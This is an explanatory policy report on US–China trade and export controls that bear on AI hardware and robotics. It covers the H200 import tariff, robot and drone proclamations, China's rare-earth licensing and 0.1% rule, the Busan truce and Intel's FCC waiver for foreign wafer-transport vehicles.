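According to Ransdell, President Trump announced on social media in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to vetted Chinese buyers and that the US government would receive 25%. Charging Nvidia directly for those exports would have been legally difficult because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

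The import tariff avoids both obstacles. Suppose Tencent orders $100 million of H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Because BIS's case-by-case review is open only to chips exported from the United States, Nvidia has the H200s sent there first, and the importer pays the 25% tariff before they go to China.

An importer that re-exports goods can normally reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out, so the Treasury keeps up to $25 million in duty on Tencent's order. The scheme also depends on the licence condition, because without it there would be no reason to bring the chips into the United States.

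The tariff clearly works as a charge on chip exports to China, although the proclamation presents it as a way to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. Its two bands fit the two chips that BIS named in its licence policy, and its rate is the one that Trump had announced. The exemptions cover most domestic uses, so the tariff can do little for American chip factories. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) describes it as a way for the government to get "a cut of permitted sales", and Gibson Dunn also reads the tariff and the licence policy as working together. Ransdell is more cautious, but calls the tariff a novel use of Section 232 if its aim was to take a share of export sales.

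It is less clear whether that is legal. The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* calls the arrangement "ingenious, but legally dubious" because it gets round the constitutional ban on export taxes. A court could agree that the arrangement is an export tax in substance. The government would answer that the importer owes the duty on entry and that some chips staying in the United States, like the bank's, are also subject to it. The question may never reach a court, since the companies that pay the tariff also need the government's permission to sell.

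The tariff revenue is modest. Nvidia's licensed sales to China of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October would have yielded at most about $600 million, and less if the chips' declared import value was below their sale price. Nvidia has since stopped shipping, so the tariff now raises almost nothing from this trade.

The 25% tariff still affects American manufacturers. A Texan company that imports H200s and builds them into servers for a German customer pays the tariff and cannot reclaim it, because no exemption covers products for export. A competitor that assembles the same servers in Mexico does not pay it, because the chips never enter the United States. Gibson Dunn warns that this could discourage companies from moving electronics production to the United States, contrary to the tariff's stated purpose.

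### Talks for robots, tariffs for drones

The robotics proclamation of 28 October 2026 is much broader than the FCC's ban on mobile robots, covering fixed robots, industrial machinery generally, and parts for both. The Commerce Department found that these machines supported about $7.1 trillion of US manufacturing shipments in 2024, while US production of such equipment was worth about $86 billion. It also warned that machines from "certain foreign entities" pose a cybersecurity risk because they handle sensitive data.

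The department found that the United States makes less of this equipment than it uses, yet leaves part of its manufacturing capacity idle. A tariff could help American plants quickly if they are idle because cheaper imports have taken their customers, but it would mainly raise costs for other manufacturers if the plants are idle because they make the wrong kinds of machine. The National Association of Manufacturers estimates that domestic producers could meet only 55% of demand, which suggests that much of the market has no quick replacement for imports.

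Trump ordered negotiations instead of imposing a tariff. Lutnick and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, must report on them within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027. Tariffs, quotas, fees and an investment programme all remain possible. The proclamation gives no tariff rate or customs codes, so importers can't yet tell which machines a tariff would cover. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) reports that this was the third Section 232 case in three months to end in talks, after aircraft and jet engines in July and wind turbines in October.

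Drones got much harsher treatment. A 13 August proclamation by Trump, described by Mondaq, imposed a 100% tariff from 3 September on docking stations, certain critical components, and drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms or have thermal cameras. Smaller drones and other components face 25%, in many cases from 9 February 2027. The FCC had already put foreign drones on the Covered List, but a listing leaves older models on the market, and the tariff makes those more expensive.

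The tariff is also more lenient towards allies than the FCC's ban. Drones from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein face a tariff of at most 15%, and British ones at most 10%, if substantially all their critical parts and technology come from those countries or the United States. The tariff on a $10,000 Japanese drone with a thermal camera is therefore $1,500 if its motors and batteries are Japanese, but $10,000 if they are Chinese.

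A company building a drone factory in the United States can import drones, parts and production equipment free of Section 232 tariffs while it builds, if the Commerce Department approves its plan and construction begins before 20 January 2029. In judging a plan, the department may consider whether the company already has an FCC conditional approval with a plan for US production. One factory project could therefore help a company avoid both the ban and the tariff. Robot makers can get an exemption from the ban in the same way, but there is no robotics tariff yet.

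### Tariffs on the metal in a machine

Industrial robots can still be subject to a tariff, because Section 232 also covers goods made largely of steel, aluminium or copper. The rate is temporarily 15% for fixed industrial machinery, compared with 50% for products made of these metals and 25% for goods that consist mostly of them. The National Association of Manufacturers' *President Trump Adjusts Section 232 Metal Tariffs* explains that the 25% and 15% rates apply to a product's full value. The importer of a robot arm therefore pays the tariff on its motors and software as well as its aluminium.

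A second proclamation changed some rates from 8 June 2026 until the end of 2027. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Aluminum, Copper and Steel Imports* (2026) describes a new 10% rate for certain foreign-made equipment if at least 85% of its steel or aluminium comes from the United States. Forklifts and other mobile machinery also got temporary relief. Steel Market Update (2026) reports that imports from several trading partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, follow separate rules.

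### The proposed tariffs on excess capacity

On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs on goods from 14 economies, arguing that their governments' policies lead them to manufacture more than a market would support. The tariffs would be imposed under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to respond to unfair foreign trade practices without showing a threat to national security. Together with the forced-labour tariffs that took effect in July, they would largely replace the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

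None of the new tariffs is in force. Companies can comment until 5 January 2027, hearings begin on 25 January, and the deadline for a final decision is 11 March. The proposed rates run from 15% for the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland to 35% for Vietnam. China's general rate would be 20%, with lower or zero rates for some goods.

The actual increases would be smaller, because the government would subtract the forced-labour tariffs of 10% or 12.5% that already apply to most of these imports. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination* (2026) puts the increase at 2.5 to 8 percentage points for most of the economies, but 22.5 points for Vietnam.

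The proposals largely spare the AI industry. Chips, servers and most chip-making machines would be exempt unless they come from China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. TSMC could therefore bring Dutch lithography machines to its American factories without paying the new tariff. Some parts for chip-testing equipment would not be exempt.

The proposed Section 301 tariffs would not apply on top of Section 232 tariffs for goods from outside China, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). The treatment of Chinese goods is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) reports that the notices contain no formula for subtracting existing tariffs, and that the Trade Representative has asked for comments on how to treat goods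 already subject to Section 232.

### What one imported machine costs

Consider a robot arm worth $100,000 that a US car factory imports from Thailand and bolts to its floor. Thailand has no special rate for metal goods. If customs officials classify the arm as fixed industrial machinery, these are the tariffs under several variations:

| Machine | Section 232 rate | Tariff | Cost with tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
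| The arm as described | 15% | $15,000 | $115,000 |
| The same arm, if it qualifies for the US-metal rate | 10% | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| The same arm, for a drone factory with an approved plan | None during construction | $0 | $100,000 |
| A new model with the arm on a wheeled base | Irrelevant without an FCC exemption | – | Not for sale |

These figures leave out freight and the ordinary customs duty, which is usually a few per cent at most on such machinery. The car factory does not also pay the forced-labour tariff, because goods subject to Section 232 tariffs are exempt from it. The excess-capacity tariff would not raise the price either. The arm's price would probably rise at the end of 2027, when the temporary rates expire. At the 25% rate for other goods made mostly of metal, it would cost $125,000.

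Much Chinese machinery still carries a 25% tariff from Trump's first term, which would bring the total for a Chinese arm at the same price to $140,000. The November proposal could add between $0 and $20,000 more, depending on which list the arm is on and how officials subtract existing tariffs.

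## China's controls on minerals, magnets and chip purchases

US tariffs raise the price of a finished robot arm, while China's main controls apply earlier in production, to the magnets in the arm's motors and the metals in those magnets. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs these export controls, and other Chinese agencies limit which foreign chips Chinese companies buy.

### Why refining matters more than mining

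A Chinese company that wants to export a listed dual-use item applies to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) for a licence and names the buyer, the end user and the purpose. Officials have 45 working days to decide. The number of mineral tariff codes under Chinese export control has tripled since 2023, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026).

The best-known items on the list are rare earths, a group of 17 metals. They are fairly plentiful, but they occur mixed together and are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. A mine sells a mixed concentrate, which a refinery separates into oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, alloys and finally magnets.

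In 2024 China mined 60% and refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths, and produced 94% of sintered permanent magnets, a strong type made by pressing and heating powder. The IEA puts China's share of those magnets in 2005 at about 50%. China's share of refining fell to 85% in 2025 because of new US projects and higher output in Malaysia (IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026)).

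China also buys raw material from abroad. In the first seven months of 2026 it imported about 63,300 tonnes of rare earths and exported about 34,700, according to customs data in Global Times' *China's Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026). A tonne of concentrate is not equivalent to a tonne of refined metal, but the figures are consistent with China processing imported ore.

A new mine in Australia or Brazil does little to help a motor maker unless somebody outside China can refine the ore and make the magnets. The IEA expects the magnet plants planned outside China to handle only about a third of the planned mine output there by 2035. One reason is that only one company outside China supplies machines for grain boundary diffusion, a process that improves a magnet's performance, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

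Being unable to get magnets is a bigger problem for carmakers than higher rare-earth prices. Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a magnet but less than 1% of a car's value. The IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, which most carmakers could pay.

### Three rounds of controls

On 3 December 2024, a day after the US rules on chip-making tools and high-bandwidth memory, China announced controls aimed only at the United States. It banned exports of dual-use goods to US military users or for military purposes. For all other US buyers, it would "in principle" refuse licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It also promised stricter checks on graphite. Gallium is used in power and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre. VOA (2026) reports that observers widely saw the controls as retaliation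 for the US chip controls.

China's April 2025 controls came two days after President Trump announced worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs. They require a licence to export seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium), and magnets that contain some of them, to any country. Neodymium, the main rare earth in the strongest magnets, is not one of the seven, so a neodymium magnet needs a licence only if it also contains dysprosium or terbium, which makers add to keep the magnet strong at high temperatures.

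A licence requirement is milder than a ban, but MOFCOM was not ready for the number of applications. China's magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, down 73% from a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). They had recovered to 5,238 tonnes by March 2026.

MOFCOM later exempted electronic components and products that Chinese factories make with the magnets (Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*). A foreign company that cannot get a licence for loose magnets may be able to buy a finished component from China instead. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave the manufacturing in China.

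On 9 October 2025, ten days after a US rule on subsidiaries (discussed below), China issued six announcements. They extended its export controls to five more rare earths, battery materials, superhard materials and the machines for processing rare earths. One restricted the transfer of Chinese know-how in mining, refining and magnet-making, which would make it harder for other countries to build their own industries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) applied Chinese licensing to goods that foreign companies make outside China.

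### The 0.1% rule and its US counterparts

Notice 61 requires foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, and parts containing them, if listed rare earths from China make up at least 0.1% of the item's value. The same rule applies to sputtering targets, the slabs of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films. The listed rare earths are the seven from April.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a German robot maker a $400 motor whose magnets contain 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.125% of the price, so the Japanese company would need Beijing's permission, even though neither company is Chinese. Under the usual US *de minimis* rule, the controlled content would have to be worth more than $100.

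The motor's buyer would also have to do the calculation. Under the notice, each seller must pass on a declaration that the next company's own product may need a licence if it can be used independently and the controlled material exceeds 0.1% of its value. If the German company builds a $20,000 robot with 30 of these motors, the dysprosium is worth $15, or 0.075%, which is below the threshold. With 50 motors it is worth $25, or 0.125%, and the robot would need a licence to leave Germany.

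Lawyers soon compared the notice with US law. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) uses US terms for the notice's provisions, and Mayer Brown (2025) compares the notice's treatment of subsidiaries to a US rule from the previous month.

| | China's Notice 61 (paused) | US counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods containing the country's materials | Licence if listed rare earths reach 0.1% of value | Licence may apply if controlled content exceeds 25%, or 10% for a few destinations; some items have no allowance |
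| Goods made abroad with the country's technology | Covers listed items made with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology | The foreign direct product rule |
| Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Refusal in principle if the parent holds 50% or more | The Affiliates Rule (suspended) |
| Advanced chips | Case by case, for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory of 256 layers or more | Varies by buyer, from case by case to a presumption of denial |

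The US rules cover many more kinds of product than the Chinese rule, although China's 0.1% threshold makes its rule look far stricter. China's list is short, and the rule does not apply to foreign machines that contain none of the listed magnets, targets or metals.

The United States and China would enforce their rules differently. BIS has fined foreign companies and can cut them off from American technology. China has little experience of penalizing foreign exporters, and it could not realistically measure the dysprosium in every motor that leaves Japan. But it can refuse a company's next order of magnets, and that threat may be enough to make a company with no other supplier comply.

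The 0.1% rule has never taken effect. MOFCOM set it to start on 1 December 2025 but suspended it on 7 November. *China*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, now lists the rule's start date as 11 January 2027.

### How magnets reach robots and chip factories

A robot needs a motor at each joint, and a humanoid has dozens of joints. Designers choose neodymium magnets because the motors must be small and light but strong enough to lift the limb. Motors in a narrow joint also get hot, so the magnets often need dysprosium or terbium, and magnets containing either element need a Chinese export licence.

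Most published estimates put the magnets in one humanoid robot at 2 to 4 kilograms. At 3 kilograms each, 100,000 humanoids would need 300 tonnes, less than China ships directly to the United States in a typical month. A million would need 3,000 tonnes, or about half a year of those shipments. Humanoid makers are still small buyers of magnets and compete for supplies with much larger customers, above all the car industry.

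Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in April that the controls introduced that month had affected production of Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use. Carmakers had more to lose because they were already producing in volume. Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, and some manufacturers had only about a week's supply of magnets, according to *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese customs data.

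Chip factories also depend on these materials. The robots that load wafers and the motors that position them inside lithography machines use magnets. Yttrium compounds, chosen because they resist corrosion, line the chambers where plasma etches the circuits. The sputtering targets on China's list contain metals such as scandium, terbium and yttrium.

Notice 61 would have affected chipmaking machines as well as chips. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* cites a report that ASML was preparing for trouble with the re-export clause and lobbying the Dutch and US governments for alternatives. Evenett summarises one assessment which found that a US processor made in a US factory could need Chinese approval for export.

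The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, about half of it in the car industry. This figure is the value of the products that depend on the materials. Actual losses would probably be much smaller, because companies would use up stocks, redesign motors or get licences. Japan cut its total rare-earth demand by 30% after Chinese restrictions in 2010, although that took years.

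### The truce and the Affiliates Rule

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended all six of its October announcements and, separately, its near-ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to US buyers. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, as Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains.

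The Affiliates Rule automatically extends the Entity List and some other US blacklists to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties, counting their stakes together. Before the rule, a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity was not covered by its parent's restrictions unless BIS had listed it too. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together meet the threshold.

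The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a factory in Vietnam, the factory is covered because its majority owner is covered, even though the listed company's economic share is only 36%. Control alone does not trigger the rule, even if a listed company has a 40% stake and most of the board seats. Evenett estimates that the rule would have added thousands of Chinese companies to the blacklist.

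The suspension does not loosen the chip controls. The Vietnamese factory still needs a licence for H200s if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. During the suspension, it can buy ordinary US laboratory equipment that its listed owner could not.

Each side also kept a narrower version of what it gave up. BIS can still add individual subsidiaries to the Entity List by name, and MOFCOM can still refuse an individual licence under the April 2025 controls. As of early December 2026, the position is:

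| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Paused to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese measures of October 2025, including the 0.1% rule | Paused to 10 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

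UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026), a Taiwanese report, notes that a shipment of gallium to the United States still needs an ordinary dual-use licence during the pause. Officials have only dropped the policy of refusing such licences, but exporters sometimes mistake a pause for the end of a control.

In November 2026, the two governments extended the pauses by only two months. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that BIS has not repealed the Affiliates Rule and can reinstate it without further notice. China extended its pause on the October measures on 9 November and its pause on the near-ban on gallium on 24 November. All of these measures return by default when the pauses end, so without a new agreement in time, the Affiliates Rule and the 0.1% rule would return almost together.

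### What the licences have delivered

The White House said after Busan that China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals, but China did not do so. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) reports that a White House summary of the two presidents' meeting in May 2026 left out the phrase, and takes the omission as a sign that Washington had accepted the licensing system.

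China began issuing general licences in December 2025. Each lasts a year and covers a set volume for one customer, so the buyer does not have to apply for every shipment. They mainly help large companies with a record of past purchases. European Union officials reported that MOFCOM was approving about 75% of applications, up from 50% in October.

Evenett compared China's magnet exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same six months in each of the four previous years. China exported 33.2 million kilograms, about a quarter more than the average for those earlier periods. Japan received 50% more than its average and the United States 9% less. The European Union received more than in any of the four earlier periods.

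The shortfall has continued. China sent the United States an average of about 504 tonnes of magnets a month in 2026, down 19% from 621 in 2024, according to Chinese customs data in The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026). Supplies of some unprocessed metals have fallen much further. China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium in the eight months from April 2025, compared with 333 in the previous eight, and aerospace companies that use it to coat engine parts were rationing it, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* (2026).

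A later CSIS analysis, summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), found in November that US rare-earth imports were still nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions. This probably reflects metals and compounds more than finished magnets, whose shipments have fallen far less. The difference matters for US policy because companies that buy magnets for their motors can mostly still get them, but companies that want to make magnets in the United States need the metals.

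Customs figures cannot show how many applications MOFCOM refused. Evenett notes that shipments also depend on demand and may fall short of what the licences allow. The figures exclude magnets inside finished products, so an American company that switched to importing whole motors would appear to have stopped buying magnets. A figure of zero can also be misleading, because the United States received no dysprosium metal after Busan but had also received none in at least one of the four earlier periods. The yttrium figures are stronger evidence, because shipments of the metal were at least 1,000 kilograms in each of those periods and then fell to zero.

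Companies' accounts support the view that licensing is part of the cause. In a survey that the US-China Business Council published in June 2026, 29% of 38 affected companies were moving to suppliers outside China, and another 47% were looking for one but had not found it. The council's members do business with China, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the problem for political reasons. MGR Online's *จีนเขี้ยว! ทรัมป์เจรจากับสีจิ้นผิงแล้ว*, a Thai report based on Reuters, adds that samarium-cobalt magnets, which aircraft and weapons makers need for their heat resistance, were almost impossible to get from China.

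The evidence on Japan conflicts. *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* (2026), from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that China tightened controls on dual-use goods for Japan in January 2026 and blacklisted twenty Japanese companies in February. CSIS counts Japan among the countries worst affected, but Evenett's data do not support the claim that China cut off Japanese buyers. Both CSIS and Evenett could be right, since national totals can rise while particular companies get nothing, and Evenett's figures stop in April.

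US officials disagree about how hard to press China. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, gave China a "passing grade" in May. White House and trade staff thought China was breaking the agreement as the US understood it, but senior officials were reluctant to say so, according to The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). By early November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was urging China to honour its commitments "fully and immediately".

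### Limits on buying foreign chips

China also restricts purchases of chips that the United States is willing to sell it, mostly by instructing companies without publishing a rule. After summoning Nvidia in July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that September to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times.

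Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese government guidance requires new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The guidance applies widely because most Chinese data centres have received some public money. According to Reuters, state funding for AI data centres has exceeded $100 billion since 2021.

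Large private companies can build data centres without state money, but the government can still stop their chips at customs, as it has with the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An official can relax an unpublished instruction for one company or one shipment without changing any law. Foreign suppliers struggle to plan for this because no published rule specifies which chips China will admit.

Chinese officials have justified the pressure on security grounds. The Cyberspace Administration asked Nvidia whether its H20 chips contained ways to track or disable them remotely, and Nvidia denied that they did. Members of the US Congress had proposed requiring location checks on exported chips, which gave the suspicion some basis.

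China's limits on foreign chip purchases make more sense as a way to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, while letting the best AI companies get some of the foreign chips they need, than as a security measure alone. If the government thought foreign chips were dangerous, it would have little reason to let ByteDance and Tencent buy any. The drawback is that US controls on chipmaking tools and memory restrict how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make, so a data centre that cannot buy Nvidia chips may have to wait for Huawei's.

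The US has similar motives for its ban on foreign-made robots. Both governments cite the risk that a foreign supplier could take control of a machine, and both protect domestic manufacturers that cannot yet supply the whole market.

### China's reasons and its response to the remote-access rule

MOFCOM defends its mineral controls much as the United States defends its chip controls. Rare earths have military as well as civilian uses, and the ministry described controls on them as "an internationally common practice" when it announced the October measures (SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025)). It says it approves exports for legitimate civilian purposes, and it links the controls to China's duties to prevent the spread of weapons.

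The military part of this argument is sound. The F-35 fighter and Tomahawk missiles contain rare-earth magnets, and a government that refuses to supply a rival's weapons is doing what the United States does with chips. The argument is much weaker for the near-ban on gallium, which covered civilian buyers in only one country. China also offered to pause its measures in return for a US concession. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Beijing hoped to use more licences as leverage, according to a report carried by The Business Times. The United States is open to similar criticism because it presented the Affiliates Rule as a national security measure, then suspended the rule in the same bargain.

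Some Chinese measures are openly retaliatory. On 5 August 2026, a week after the FCC listed foreign robots and inverters, China tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States and imposed sanctions on seven US companies. It also stopped US certification bodies from conducting regular factory inspections for China's mandatory product-safety mark. On the same day, it opened its first national security investigation under its Foreign Trade Law, into printers and copiers. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing by a Japanese centre for trade-control research, quotes MOFCOM as saying that the US actions left it no choice. The printer investigation resembles a US Section 232 case and suggests that China is building its own import control.

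China has so far responded to the remote-access rule only with statements. On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, MOFCOM expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026)). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of interfering in China's normal trade and technological cooperation with other countries, an objection that applies to the rule but would also apply to Notice 61.

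The rule matters a great deal to China. Before its release, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept minerals flowing. US officials present the rule as closing a loophole in old restrictions, which would leave the bargain intact if China accepts that description.

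China could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on the gallium ban end on 27 November as scheduled. Instead, it extended the pause a week after its protest. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension is short, though, and the day after China announced it, the United States proposed its tariffs on excess capacity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the October measures and the Affiliates Rule are due to return.

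## Where the rules conflict, overlap or leave gaps

Different offices wrote these rules under different laws, but a company has to comply with all of them. The combined effect can be weaker or stronger than any one office intended.

### Four ways in which the rules interact

A *gap* exists when a rule controls a sale but no rule controls a service that gives the customer the same thing. Until November 2026, most of the industry understood US law to allow a Chinese company that could not buy H200s to rent them in Malaysia. The remote-access rule closed that gap for what BIS calls "overseas data centers", but not for data centres in the United States.

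A *conflict* arises when one rule obstructs what another policy promotes. The US government uses tariffs and trade deals to bring chip production to the country, but its ban on foreign-made robots made it harder for Intel to maintain the vehicles that carry wafers through its American plants.

A *cumulative burden* builds up when several regimes apply to one product. The maker of a new foreign drone needs an exemption from the FCC's ban, and the importer then pays a tariff of up to 100%. The two regimes share some paperwork, but their decisions remain separate. According to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026), the drone proclamation directs the Commerce Department to align its requirements for US production plans with the FCC's approval process.

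*Retaliation in another sector* occurs when a government answers a control on one product with a control on a different one. For example, China tightened controls on drone-related exports after the FCC listed foreign robots and inverters. American drone makers, who had nothing to do with the inverter rule, may now find Chinese parts harder to get.

### Intel's wafer vehicles

Automated guided vehicles carry wafers and supplies between the machines in Intel's plants. Infobae (2026) describes them as following rails or set routes, almost always under human supervision. Japanese companies such as Murata Machinery and Daifuku usually make these vehicles, but Intel named the models it uses only in a confidential annex to its request.

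Intel could keep using vehicles it already owned after the July ban, but maintaining them was a problem because the FCC's waiver for older robots covers only software and firmware updates that reduce harm to "U.S. consumers". If a supplier discontinued a vehicle's wireless card, fitting a different one could break the rules. It was also unclear whether an update to a factory vehicle protects consumers.

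Intel could not be sure that the ban applied to its vehicles, because the FCC had said only that guided vehicles "may" fall under it. Any of its vehicles that run solely on rails probably never needed a waiver. Intel told the FCC it was asking "out of an abundance of caution", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots*.

Intel applied on 16 October 2026. It argued that the vehicles were critical to its US chip production, that no American supplier made suitable ones, and that replacing the fleet could take years. It warned that the transport system would be difficult to maintain without software, firmware and hardware changes.

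The claim about American suppliers is plausible. The Department of War approved guided vehicles from Volley Automation, a Colorado company, that same month, but Volley would not have needed approval if its vehicles counted as American. The approval also does not show that the vehicles could work in a cleanroom, where stray particles can ruin a wafer.

The FCC granted the request on 22 October, for one year. The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on other outlets' accounts of the order, reports that the FCC wanted to prevent "potential disruptions in the availability of domestic semiconductor manufacturing services for Intel's customers". This reasoning fits the usual legal test. The FCC may waive one of its rules if special circumstances justify it, the waiver would serve the public interest better than the rule, and the waiver would not undermine the rule's purpose.

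The waiver lets Intel change the software, firmware and physical parts of the vehicles it identified. It does not let Intel buy new foreign models, contrary to the title of the Tom's Hardware article. The FCC can relax its own rule on changes, but it cannot exempt a new model from the Covered List without a determination from the Department of War.

Other chipmakers may need the same relief. Tom's Hardware mentions TSMC, which plans 12 more chip plants and four packaging plants in Arizona, as well as Samsung's new plant in Texas and Elon Musk's Terafab. The waiver leaves several questions open for them:

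- Intel's list of models is confidential, so another company cannot tell whether the FCC has already accepted the vehicles it uses.
- The FCC has not said whether it would give the same weight to a plant that is still under construction, whose customers do not yet depend on it.
- A new plant can buy vehicles that the FCC authorized before 28 July, but it would need a waiver of its own to change their hardware later. A newer foreign model needs a conditional approval.
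- Intel's waiver ends in October 2027. If replacing the fleet really takes years, Intel will have to ask again.

A conditional approval for the vehicles' manufacturer would last longer and would help every chipmaker that buys from it. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear why the Japanese suppliers have not applied. The requirement to commit to production in the United States may deter them, since chip plants may not buy enough vehicles to justify building a factory there. Only producers can apply, so Intel cannot apply in their place, even though a ban would hurt the chipmaker most.

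### How the inverter entry changed in 23 days

The inverter entry of 28 July 2026 had two conditions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices to the Covered* (2026). The product had to be a "bidirectional" device or system that converts direct current to alternating current, or the reverse. It also had to have a component that allowed remote communication, control or monitoring through, in the firm's paraphrase, "Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or other comparable connections".

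Both conditions were unclear. Most solar inverters convert power in only one direction, but the definition listed microinverters and string inverters, two common types of solar inverter, as examples of bidirectional devices. It was also unclear whether an Ethernet cable counted as a similar connection. Akin told clients in *Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices Added to FCC's Covered List* that inverters with only wired connections might escape the ban and that it expected the FCC to confirm this soon.

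On 20 August the FCC ruled the other way. The FCC (2026) adopted a new definition from the Department of War, under which a power inverter is a device that does both of the following:

- It changes direct current to alternating current and is meant to run in parallel with an electric utility, supplying shared loads and sometimes delivering power to the utility. Bidirectional devices can qualify.
- It contains a component for remote communication, control or monitoring, wired or wireless, or its design allows someone to add one.

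The first condition limited the entry to equipment that works with the grid. The second widened the entry, or at least resolved an ambiguity against the industry. An inverter with an empty slot for a network card now meets the second condition, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by selling the card separately.

Neither definition mentions data centres, so whether their equipment is covered depends on the wording. The most important case is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps servers running during a power cut. The common type converts the grid's alternating current to direct current, which charges a battery, and then converts it back for the servers. Under the July wording, this type could count as a bidirectional system, and many of these units have network connections for monitoring. The August wording does not cover a UPS that never sends power to the grid.

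The table below applies both definitions to foreign-made equipment with a network connection. The FCC has confirmed the last answer for August. **All the other answers are inferences from the text.**

| Equipment | On the list from 28 July? | On the list after 20 August? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-storage inverter connected to the grid | Yes | Yes |
| Solar inverter connected to the grid | Probably, despite "bidirectional" | Yes |
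| Fuel-cell inverter that runs alongside the grid | Unclear | Yes, if it can deliver power to the grid |
| UPS that supplies only the servers | Probably, unless its connection is wired | No |
| UPS that can also deliver battery power to the grid | Probably, unless its connection is wired | Probably |
| Variable-speed drive for a cooling fan | Possibly | No |
| Server power supply, which converts only to direct current | Possibly | No |

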